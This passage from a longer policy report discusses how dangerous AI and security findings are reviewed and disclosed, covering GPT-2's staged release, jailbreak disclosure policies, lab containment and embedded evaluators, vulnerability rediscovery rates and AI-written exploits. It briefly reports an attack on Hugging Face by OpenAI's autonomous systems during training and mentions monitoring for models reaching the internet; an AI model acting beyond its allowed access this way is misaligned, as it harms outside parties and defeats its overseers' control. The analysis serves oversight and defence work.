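People who regularly run AI safety experiments are better placed than outsiders to judge how dangerous a result is, because the danger often depends on details that outsiders miss. A paper about making a model lie gives an attacker almost nothing if the model is tiny and the technique is standard, even though the paper may sound alarming. A dull-looking improvement to a testing method might help an attacker far more.

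A researcher's colleagues can also act at once. Under the US biology policy of July 2026, the independent review body aims to review an ordinary project within 90 days. An AI laboratory might finish several experiments in that time. A colleague who notices a problem can suggest a smaller model or cut a detail from the paper the same afternoon.

Laboratories also have selfish reasons to review their work. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, points out that internal review can spare an organisation legal trouble and bad publicity, and can reassure its staff.

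But the Partnership has doubts about researchers' judgement. Few have training in risk assessment, and their incentives conflict, because their careers depend on publishing but secrecy keeps an advance from competitors. If the review is too cumbersome, people will look for ways round it, so the Partnership suggests clearing low-risk work quickly and examining the rest more carefully.

### GPT-2's staged release

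In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in a plausible style. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a paper but released only a small version of the model, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a trained model) instead of the full version's 1.5 billion.

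OpenAI then released larger versions in stages: 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases it watched for misuse, and outside groups studied whether readers believed the model's text and whether software could detect it. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and academics complained that they couldn't check its results. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's restraint had delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months.

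It is hard to say whether the delay in releasing GPT-2 prevented any harm. The absence of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that the model was never very dangerous, and nobody could observe what an immediate release would have done. The delay did give researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text. It also showed that a laboratory can change its plans as evidence comes in, without waiting for a regulator to amend a rule.

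Staged release of weights soon gave way to a stricter practice. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, where it could cut off users who broke the rules. In 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered. The Partnership had warned that a company might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

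### Publication norms and conference rules

The Partnership on AI tried to turn such one-off decisions into common practice. Its white paper makes six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It also describes choices that lie between full publication and silence. Researchers can:

- delay publication until safeguards are ready;
- release weaker versions first and watch what people do with them;
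- wait for an event, such as another group coming close to the same result;
- announce a publication date in advance so that others can prepare;
- set a date on which to reconsider.

They can also divide up the work, for example by publishing a finding but keeping back the trained model.

Coordinated disclosure is harder to borrow from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, but a researcher who discovers how to make convincing fake video has no obvious person to tell, because the weakness is in human eyesight. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe drew a similar contrast in 2020. The Partnership considers the option of telling people who work on detecting fakes, but somebody has to check who really does such work, and asking around reveals that the technique exists.

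Voluntary norms fail when only some people follow them. A competitor may launch a similar system while a careful company is still working on safeguards, or a student may rebuild a withheld system from the parts its makers thought safe to publish. A conference that requires authors to share all their data may reject a paper that withholds some as a precaution.

Conferences can apply one rule to many laboratories at once. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on how their research might affect society. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist, to which it has since added a question about safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. Reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. ICML, another large conference, also asks for an impact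 statement.

Security conferences tend to ask for more detail. For its 2025 meeting, USENIX Security required authors to discuss the ethics of their work and expected them to share their code and data unless they could justify withholding them. Making openness the default but allowing exceptions is sensible for attack research.

Ethics reviewers can still miss a problem. In 2021 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted a paper by University of Minnesota researchers who had sent deliberately flawed patches to Linux developers to see whether anyone would notice. The university's ethics board had decided that this wasn't research on human subjects. Nobody had consulted the developers, who were harmed by the experiment and recognised the problem immediately. They were furious and banned contributions from the whole university, and the researchers withdrew the paper.

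Conference rules apply after the experiment, which is also a weakness of journal review in biology. They are even weaker in AI, where companies often announce results on their own websites without submitting them to a conference.

### Reporting AI flaws to developers

Researchers can use something close to coordinated disclosure when a flaw is in one company's model. In 2023 a team that included Google DeepMind researchers found a way to extract pieces of ChatGPT's training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published 90 days later.

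Other researchers feared that a company would suspend their accounts or sue them for testing its model. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to do either to people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A year later Longpre and another group of co-authors proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a coordination centre that would send each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. The centre would help because an attack on one model often works on others, and a researcher may not know whom to contact at a dozen companies.

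Transluce, a non-profit AI research laboratory, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that divides flaws into two groups. One group, security vulnerabilities, covers flaws that are clearly defined, could soon lead to harm and have a feasible technical fix. These include the worst jailbreaks, such as those that work on almost any request. Transluce generally reports these to the developer first and publishes within 60 days.

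For behavioural flaws such as flattery, deception and harm to users' mental health, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, because waiting may achieve nothing. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions and nobody knows how to stop it, withholding the finding for 60 days won't produce a fix. Publishing at least lets people choose a safer product, and it gives attackers very little help.

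Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially if the model's weights are public and nobody can repair every copy. It may also withhold some examples of an attack, because a developer could otherwise pass a second test by blocking the published examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

The policy also pressures developers to protect researchers. Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that offers researchers no legal protection or has a record of retaliating against them, so a company that wants time to prepare a fix has a reason to promise not to sue. Transluce is only one organisation, but AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluators, requires them to publish a disclosure policy and follow it.

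### Reviews inside OpenAI

Laboratories also review models long before the public can use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next.

The research stage relies mainly on containment. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A halt order stops a research model's output within 35 seconds. No outside regulator could react that fast, so even a strict law would have to rely on the laboratory's own systems in an emergency.

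OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

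OpenAI still makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the process. The leaders know the model well, but they also worry about revenue and competitors.

### What outside evaluators may publish

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the evidence about its models could help malicious people or competitors. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

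How much the public learns depends on the contracts.

| Evaluator | What the company can remove or ask to remove | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended heavily on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions |
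| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

METR is a non-profit that tests advanced models, and six of its staff now have access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. That amounts to a veto over one important subject, since those models may be the company's newest. The safety committee of OpenAI's board will get the full report.

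Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company stop Apollo from publishing a true statement that only OpenAI's employees could prove.

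Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a jailbreak, as it is for a software flaw. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's safety tests are poor, because publishing it doesn't make readers more vulnerable.

#### How the first arrangements have worked

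METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026) replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to supply the missing material and accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The redactions may be justified, since results that speed up AI development are dual-use. But the same information is commercially valuable, and readers can't tell whether each redaction was made because of dual-use risk or commercial value.

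The arrangement has still revealed something the public wouldn't otherwise have known. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In its private report, the company was less certain and considered it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). After seeing the private version, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

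OpenAI's programme has started less smoothly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having serious conversations with staff who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

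In December Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a warning from researchers at the safety group Nightingale that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Whoever is right about the agreement, OpenAI controls Apollo's access, and Apollo has little leverage beyond complaining in public.

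### The case for outside review

Supporters of outside review argue that a laboratory shouldn't be the only judge of its own work. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), evaluators who test a finished model also arrive too late. The paper cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before the model was final, so testing the final version couldn't have caught it.

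Self-governance has another weakness even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose ten laboratories independently discover the same dangerous result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If ten laboratories independently decide whether to publish a dangerous result, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious member of a group decides the outcome for everyone. The chance is lower if the laboratories share information and assumptions, because they will make more similar mistakes. A single board with the same 5% error rate would release the result only 5% of the time, but it could also suppress a useful warning that at least one of the ten laboratories would have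 published.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues emphasise in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. They recommend that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards with members from their safety and security teams. Researchers would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before the company published a finding or shared a model. The company would store withheld findings in time-stamped private repositories. Researchers could then prove later that they had been first, which would remove one incentive to publish too soon.

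These boards would separate the reviewers from the people who want to publish, but not from the company. They are therefore a stricter form of self-governance, and would do little about a commercial interest that the whole company shares. They also would not solve the problem of ten laboratories deciding separately, unless the boards consulted one another.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for legislation. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Amodei would also make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. White calls this a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement", that is, on AI helping create better AI.

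Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But a legal right of access would solve the problem Apollo describes, because OpenAI could no longer decide alone what an evaluator may see.

The Singapore Consensus doesn't settle who should review dangerous work. Casper and Mindermann call it a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document". But they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If laboratories already know how to avoid a problem but don't, their expertise is a weaker argument for leaving them in charge.

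In biology, US reviewers have power because the government pays for much of the research. A virologist who skips the review can lose federal money for up to five years, but the policy misses companies that pay for their own research. The same condition on AI grants would affect universities but miss the companies with the strongest models, which also pay for their own work. Amodei's rules would cover those companies, but they are aimed at frontier developers, so a university team that trains a small model to misbehave would still answer mainly to its own institution and to the conference where it hopes to publish.

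## Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Anyone deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding has to judge whether defenders or attackers will gain more from it. The answer varies by field, and most of the useful measurements come from software.

### Who gains from a published finding

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing a finding helps defenders more than attackers. It covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a finding that helps attackers more might still be worth publishing for its medical or economic benefits.

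Publication gives attackers nothing new if they would have discovered the method themselves or heard about it from other attackers. Even a method that is new to them helps only if they can use it, which depends on whether they read research, how complete the published method is, and what else they need, such as equipment or training.

Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A beginner can do little with a technical description of a browser flaw, and a good intelligence agency may already know about the flaw. Researchers can change who falls in the zone by choosing what to release. Working attack code helps beginners, while the weights of a trained AI model help groups that couldn't afford to train one.

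The same questions apply to defenders, along with three others. How many more people will work on a defence once they know about the threat? Is an effective defence possible? And how hard is it to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common argument that a team may as well publish because another team soon will, since every team could use it. The possibility that attackers will make the same discovery themselves is still relevant to the decision, because researchers can't prevent that by keeping quiet.

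The model gives different answers for a software flaw, a pathogen and an AI capability:

| | Flaw in a web browser | Mutations that let a virus escape a vaccine | Method for cloning a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because many people search the same code | Less often, because the experiments take a laboratory and rare skills | Some governments would, most fraudsters wouldn't |
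| Could they use it? | Easily, if the publication includes attack code | Only with laboratory skills and equipment | Easily, if researchers release the trained model |
| Is there a defence? | A patch, often within weeks | Perhaps a new vaccine, after a long wait | Partial ones, such as detecting fake voices |
| How does it reach people? | Often by automatic update | Through factories and clinics | Companies and families have to change their habits |

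Publishing the browser flaw is likely to help defenders, at least after the maker has had time to write a patch. Publishing the mutations is much riskier, since a vaccine may never arrive, and there is still none for HIV.

Voice cloning is hard to defend against because people trust voices they know, and normally have good reason to. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it would require monitoring ordinary calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter the fake news the model wrote, the articles that got through were harder to detect.

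Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against borrowing the norms of computer security. OpenAI had called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. One of the students who copied the model criticised the delay, noting that software researchers often wait only about a month to disclose a flaw. But a software maker can use that month to write a patch, and there is no equivalent fix for damage to the public's trust in written text. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

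That conclusion is reasonable for fake voices and fake news, but AI can also threaten things that people know how to patch, such as web browsers. The model is therefore more useful when applied to the thing under attack than to "AI research" as a whole.

### How often two people find the same flaw

The case for publishing a software flaw is stronger if attackers are likely to find it anyway. Researchers estimate that likelihood from how often different people independently find the same flaw, and two studies from 2017 reached quite different figures.

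Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used data from 2002 to 2016 to study 207 exploits, or working attack programs, from a private group they call BUSBY. At the end of each year, they counted the flaws in BUSBY's stock that others had found and made public, then removed them before the next count. The median was 5.76% of the stock per year, or 0.87% when they counted every 90 days instead. Over the 14 years, about 40% of the flaws became public, including a few that BUSBY disclosed itself.

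The 5.76% figure may be too reassuring. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, which at a constant rate would mean losing about 13% a year. The estimates differ partly because the second covers only 127 exploits whose flaws were either still secret or known to have become public, while the first also includes flaws whose status is less certain. The first is also a median, so a few years of heavy losses have little effect on it.

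Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and possibly unusual. It adds that the data show how often flaws become public, while critics of government secrecy worry more about rival states finding them. A rival that found one of BUSBY's flaws would probably keep it secret. Ablon, in slides for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, agreed that comparing several private collections would be better.

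In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of software projects and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 12.7% |

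An earlier version of the study gave higher figures, which Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* reports as 15% to 20% within a year. The team lowered the figures after finding that some of Chrome's duplicates came from the same person or from Google's automatic testing.

Even the corrected figures are probably too low. Few people report a flaw once a patch exists, criminals don't report flaws, and projects often keep poor records. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records list only one of them.

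The studies also measured different kinds of search. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups like BUSBY look for different flaws and use different techniques from people who report flaws publicly. Ablon and Bogart's figures are therefore a better guide to an intelligence agency's secret stock of flaws, while those of Herr and colleagues are a better guide to a flaw just reported in a popular browser.

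#### Since AI began finding flaws

Duplicate reports have become much more common in some projects. Willy Tarreau, a software developer quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that the Linux kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day. Most are correct. Tarreau says the list never got duplicates before and now gets them daily. Clemens Lang of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, described the same pattern among groups using language models. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand describes reporting a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing. Ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks.

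Experiments suggest that a second finder doesn't need the best model to rediscover a flaw. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten cheaper models source code containing flaws that AI had already found, and gave credit only for identifying the exact flaw. No single run found most of the flaws, but repeated runs together did. Four runs of a model found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one run, and spreading the runs across different models found even more.

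Flaws found by the strongest models may be harder to find again. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three models could find six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos when told which file to search for each one. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable estimate, and stronger models have come out since.

None of this gives a yearly rate to compare with the 2017 studies. *SoK*, a review of AI's ability to find and fix flaws (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, November 2026), still cited Ablon and Bogart's 5.7%.

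#### What a higher rate would mean

Suppose first that the old yearly rate still holds and is constant through the year. The chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within 90 days is:

1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4%

Now suppose that AI has raised the rate to 20% a month. This number is only an assumption. Over three months the chance becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.20)³ ≈ 49%

| Assumed rate | Found again within 30 days | Found again within 90 days |
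|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% a month | 20% | 49% |

Cutting a deadline from 90 days to 30 prevents less than one rediscovery per hundred flaws at the old rate, but 29 at the assumed new rate. This reasoning is behind the shorter deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic announced in November.

But the rate of rediscovery isn't constant. In the Android data, 13.9% of flaws had a second report within a month, and only 21.9% within a year. If the first month's rate had continued, 83% would have had one within a year. Some flaws are easy to find, and several people find them at about the same time, while others stay hidden for years. If flaws found by AI follow the same pattern, many duplicates will appear in the first few weeks, so a 30-day deadline will prevent fewer of them than the table suggests.

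The table also counts every rediscovery as a danger, although the people who file duplicate reports are mostly trying to help. If one finder in ten were an attacker, a total rediscovery rate of 20% a month would include about 2% from attackers, or about 6% over 90 days. Nobody knows the real proportion, because attackers don't report what they find.

### What happens after disclosure

Publishing software flaws gets them fixed faster, as Schneier argued. In a study of software makers' responses in the 2000s, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public. In another study, Arora and two colleagues recorded attacks on decoy computers and found that attacks jumped when a patch revealed a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined.

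Attackers also respond to how much researchers publish. In a 2015 study, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared flaws published in full with flaws disclosed more narrowly. Attacks on the fully published flaws started earlier, spread faster and reached more targets, though the total number of attacks was about the same. The effect was stronger when many flaws came out at once and defenders were busy, which is worrying for 2026.

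Secrecy doesn't stop attacks either. According to research cited by Lbath and colleagues, attackers who exploit a secret flaw do so for an average of 312 days before it becomes public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a 2012 study which found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Both findings can be true because a few capable attackers may use a secret flaw against carefully chosen targets, and disclosure then makes it available to everybody.

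Mosk studied what happened when Project Glasswing gave 13 large American organisations, mostly technology firms, early access to Mythos Preview. Their public disclosures of flaws more than doubled compared with those of Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't serve. The organisations fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the programme.

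This encouraging result shows that disclosing many more flaws didn't bring a matching increase in attacks. It doesn't show that attacks fell. The number of exploited flaws stayed about the same while the number of disclosed flaws rose, so the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited would have fallen even if attackers had carried on as before. Mosk thinks the firms were finding flaws that attackers hadn't discovered yet.

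The firms in the study also had unusual advantages. Most had large security teams fixing their own products, and Anthropic had chosen them partly for their importance. Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they work under different disclosure rules. Mosk couldn't observe whether customers installed the patches.

Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the 13 organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Giving a capability to a few defenders may therefore have helped others by sending human researchers to software the model hadn't searched.

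The security company VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited flaws discovered by AI at about the same rate as all flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the rate was 1.3%, or 14 of 1,061 flaws. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the VulnCheck report, called AI discovery "overhyped" on the evidence so far, according to The Next Web. But the data cover only the first half of 2026, before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, and they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

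### How quickly a patch becomes an attack

Attackers used to need time to turn a patch into a working attack. BUSBY's experts took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a flaw, although some exploits took a day and one took more than two and a half years.

AI can make turning security patches into exploits much faster. In 2026 Anand downloaded the changes from a set of security patches for React, a tool for building websites, and used a language model to write a working exploit in 30 minutes. Experienced specialists used to need days, according to The Decoder. Because Anand is an experienced specialist, the example doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

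Real attackers have also moved quickly in some cases. Within days, Iranian attackers were using Copy Fail, the Linux flaw whose finders published attack code. Another Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, was meant to stay private for five days while distributors prepared patches. Other people published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

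These cases may not be typical. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 public records of flaws from the past decade and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but neither the time from disclosure to attack nor the time from report to fix had changed noticeably.

The most likely explanation is that attackers ignore most flaws. If AI lets them attack a few valuable targets within hours, the typical interval across thousands of flaws may hardly change. Defenders can't predict which flaws attackers will choose, so installing important patches immediately is still sensible.

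Many organisations install patches slowly. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for software on office computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. If an attacker needs 30 minutes to exploit a flaw and a company needs six months to patch it, withholding the technical details for another few weeks does little to protect the machines patched last, and installing patches faster would help much more.

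### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Publication helps defenders only if somebody has time to act on it. Anthropic's public dashboard gives an unusually detailed picture of where the work piles up. It covers open-source software, and these were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
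| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, so false alarms weren't the main obstacle among these. The rate may be lower for the rest, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious flaws. About 28,000 candidates had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer.

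Anthropic later learned that other people had already reported some of the confirmed flaws. The headline totals don't count these separately, though a separate count would be a good measure of how often flaws are rediscovered now that AI is used to find them.

Dividing 629 fixes by 5,087 reports gives about 12%. This is not the share of flaws that maintainers will eventually fix, mainly because many reports are recent. Suppose a company sends 1,000 reports on the first day of each month from January to April, and maintainers fix every flaw three months after it is reported. By 2 April, the company would have sent 4,000 reports and seen 1,000 fixes. The apparent repair rate would be 25%, even though maintainers would go on to fix every flaw.

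Anthropic also misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them. Some of the 3,225 flaws reported without review may be false alarms that need no fix. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. To measure repair properly, Anthropic would have to track every report sent in a given month and state how many of the reported flaws had been fixed after 30, 90 and 180 days.

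In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. The true average may be longer, because maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and an average based on finished patches would leave out the slow ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Even with these corrections, flaws in much open-source software are being found faster than developers can fix them. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number of flaws recorded for a kernel release rose from under 500 in version 6.14 to nearly 2,000 in version 7.2. Most of the flaws aren't new, but the developers now have to deal with them all.

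Well-staffed organisations are coping better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and the firms in Mosk's study kept up their usual speed. An organisation that owns the code can find a flaw and assign an engineer to it the same day, whereas volunteers first have to understand a stranger's report and may have a hundred more waiting.

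Publishing software flaws along with their fixes seems to help defenders more than attackers when a capable team maintains the software and users install updates. The case is much weaker for neglected software. Publishing a flaw may attract a volunteer to fix it, but the same volunteers face thousands of other new reports, while an attacker needs only one of the reported flaws.

### What this can't show about biology

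Software researchers can count rediscoveries and attacks because there are thousands of flaws, most have public ID numbers, and attacks are common. Biology has no comparable record of dangerous findings, and deliberate biological attacks are so rare that nobody can estimate how often publication leads to one.

Scientists sometimes reach similar results independently. In 2011, Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams both reported bird flu viruses that spread between ferrets. But one example doesn't show how often this happens, and both teams had public money and advanced laboratories, so it is weak evidence of what an attacker could have discovered alone.

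A high rate of rediscovery would also have different consequences in biology than in software. If there were a 49% chance that someone else would find a software flaw within 90 days, the maker could respond by patching it faster. If a dangerous mutation were equally likely to be rediscovered, vaccine makers should hear about it immediately, but publishing it could still arm attackers long before a vaccine was ready.

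If attackers exploit 1.3% of software flaws, defenders can often contain the damage and restore their systems from backups. But the harm from misusing even one of a hundred published methods for making a pandemic virus could outweigh the benefits of all the others, so the low share of exploited software flaws isn't reassuring about biology either.

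## Do the listed controls reduce the threats?

The pairing rule is based on the assumption that a control listed next to a threat will reduce that threat, but finding out whether it does requires inspections and tests.

### Four claims in one entry

Suppose a company's threat catalogue pairs "thief signs in with a stolen password" with "two-step login". A reader can conclude from this pairing that the company is safe from stolen passwords only if four separate claims are true.

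| Claim | How to check it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The control exists | Look for a product or method | For some threats, nobody has invented one |
| The company has installed it | Count the accounts that use it | Contractors' accounts don't have it |
| It works against this threat | Have testers sign in with a known password | An old email program skips the second step |
| It still works when thieves adapt | Have testers look for a way round it | A fake login page captures the password and the code |

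The publisher of a catalogue can't know whether each reader has installed the controls it lists. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, shut down its main pipeline in 2021 after criminals logged in to its network with a password that had already leaked. Rahman and Williams (2022) point out in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* that NIST's catalogue already had a control for managing passwords. They also describe how a partly installed control can fail. If a company monitors only its desktop computers, for example, an attacker can run malicious commands on its mobile devices.

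### How many attacks have a listed control

Rahman and Williams used the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping to check 298 NIST controls against the 188 techniques then in ATT&CK. They also drew on MITRE's records of which techniques 125 criminal groups and 544 malicious programs had used, to give more weight to common attacks.

They scored each control on seven measures. The simplest is the number of techniques the control addresses. Two others show how well it covers each of the attackers' goals and all the goals on average. A measure of redundancy counts the alternatives that would remain if the control failed. Two more show what share of the recorded attackers the control affects, and what share of each attacker's techniques it addresses. The last adds up the risk of those techniques, where:

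risk = share of attackers who use the technique × severity

Severity here is an estimate based on how many other goals attackers pursue alongside the technique, not on the damage they cause.

At least one control addressed 135 of the 188 techniques, a coverage of 72%. The other 53 had none. Coverage varied greatly with what the attacker was trying to do:

| Attacker's goal | Techniques | Techniques with a control |
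|---|---|---|
| Get into the system | 9 | 9 |
| Steal passwords | 15 | 15 |
| Avoid detection | 40 | 31 |
| Explore the victim's system | 29 | 10 |
| Research the victim beforehand | 10 | 1 |
| Prepare accounts, servers and tools | 7 | 0 |

The last two rows have gaps because attackers do this work on their own computers or with public information, where the victim can hardly interfere. The gaps for exploring a system are more worrying. About 42% of the recorded attackers looked up basic information about the computer they had broken into, and no control in the mapping addressed this. Four of the ten techniques with the highest risk scores had no control, and all four were ways of exploring a system.

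A technique with no listed control may still be detectable. Rahman and Williams advise organisations to focus on detecting such techniques, and to shut down the affected parts of a system if a suspicious program starts gathering information about that system.

#### Which controls mattered most

Only 101 of the 298 controls addressed any technique. The other 197 may still be useful, since NIST's catalogue also covers privacy, accidents and physical dangers such as fire, whereas ATT&CK covers only deliberate attacks on computers. Even among the 101, half addressed no more than six techniques each. A few very broad controls did most of the work:

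| Control | Techniques addressed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the system | 120 |
| Choosing secure settings | 111 |
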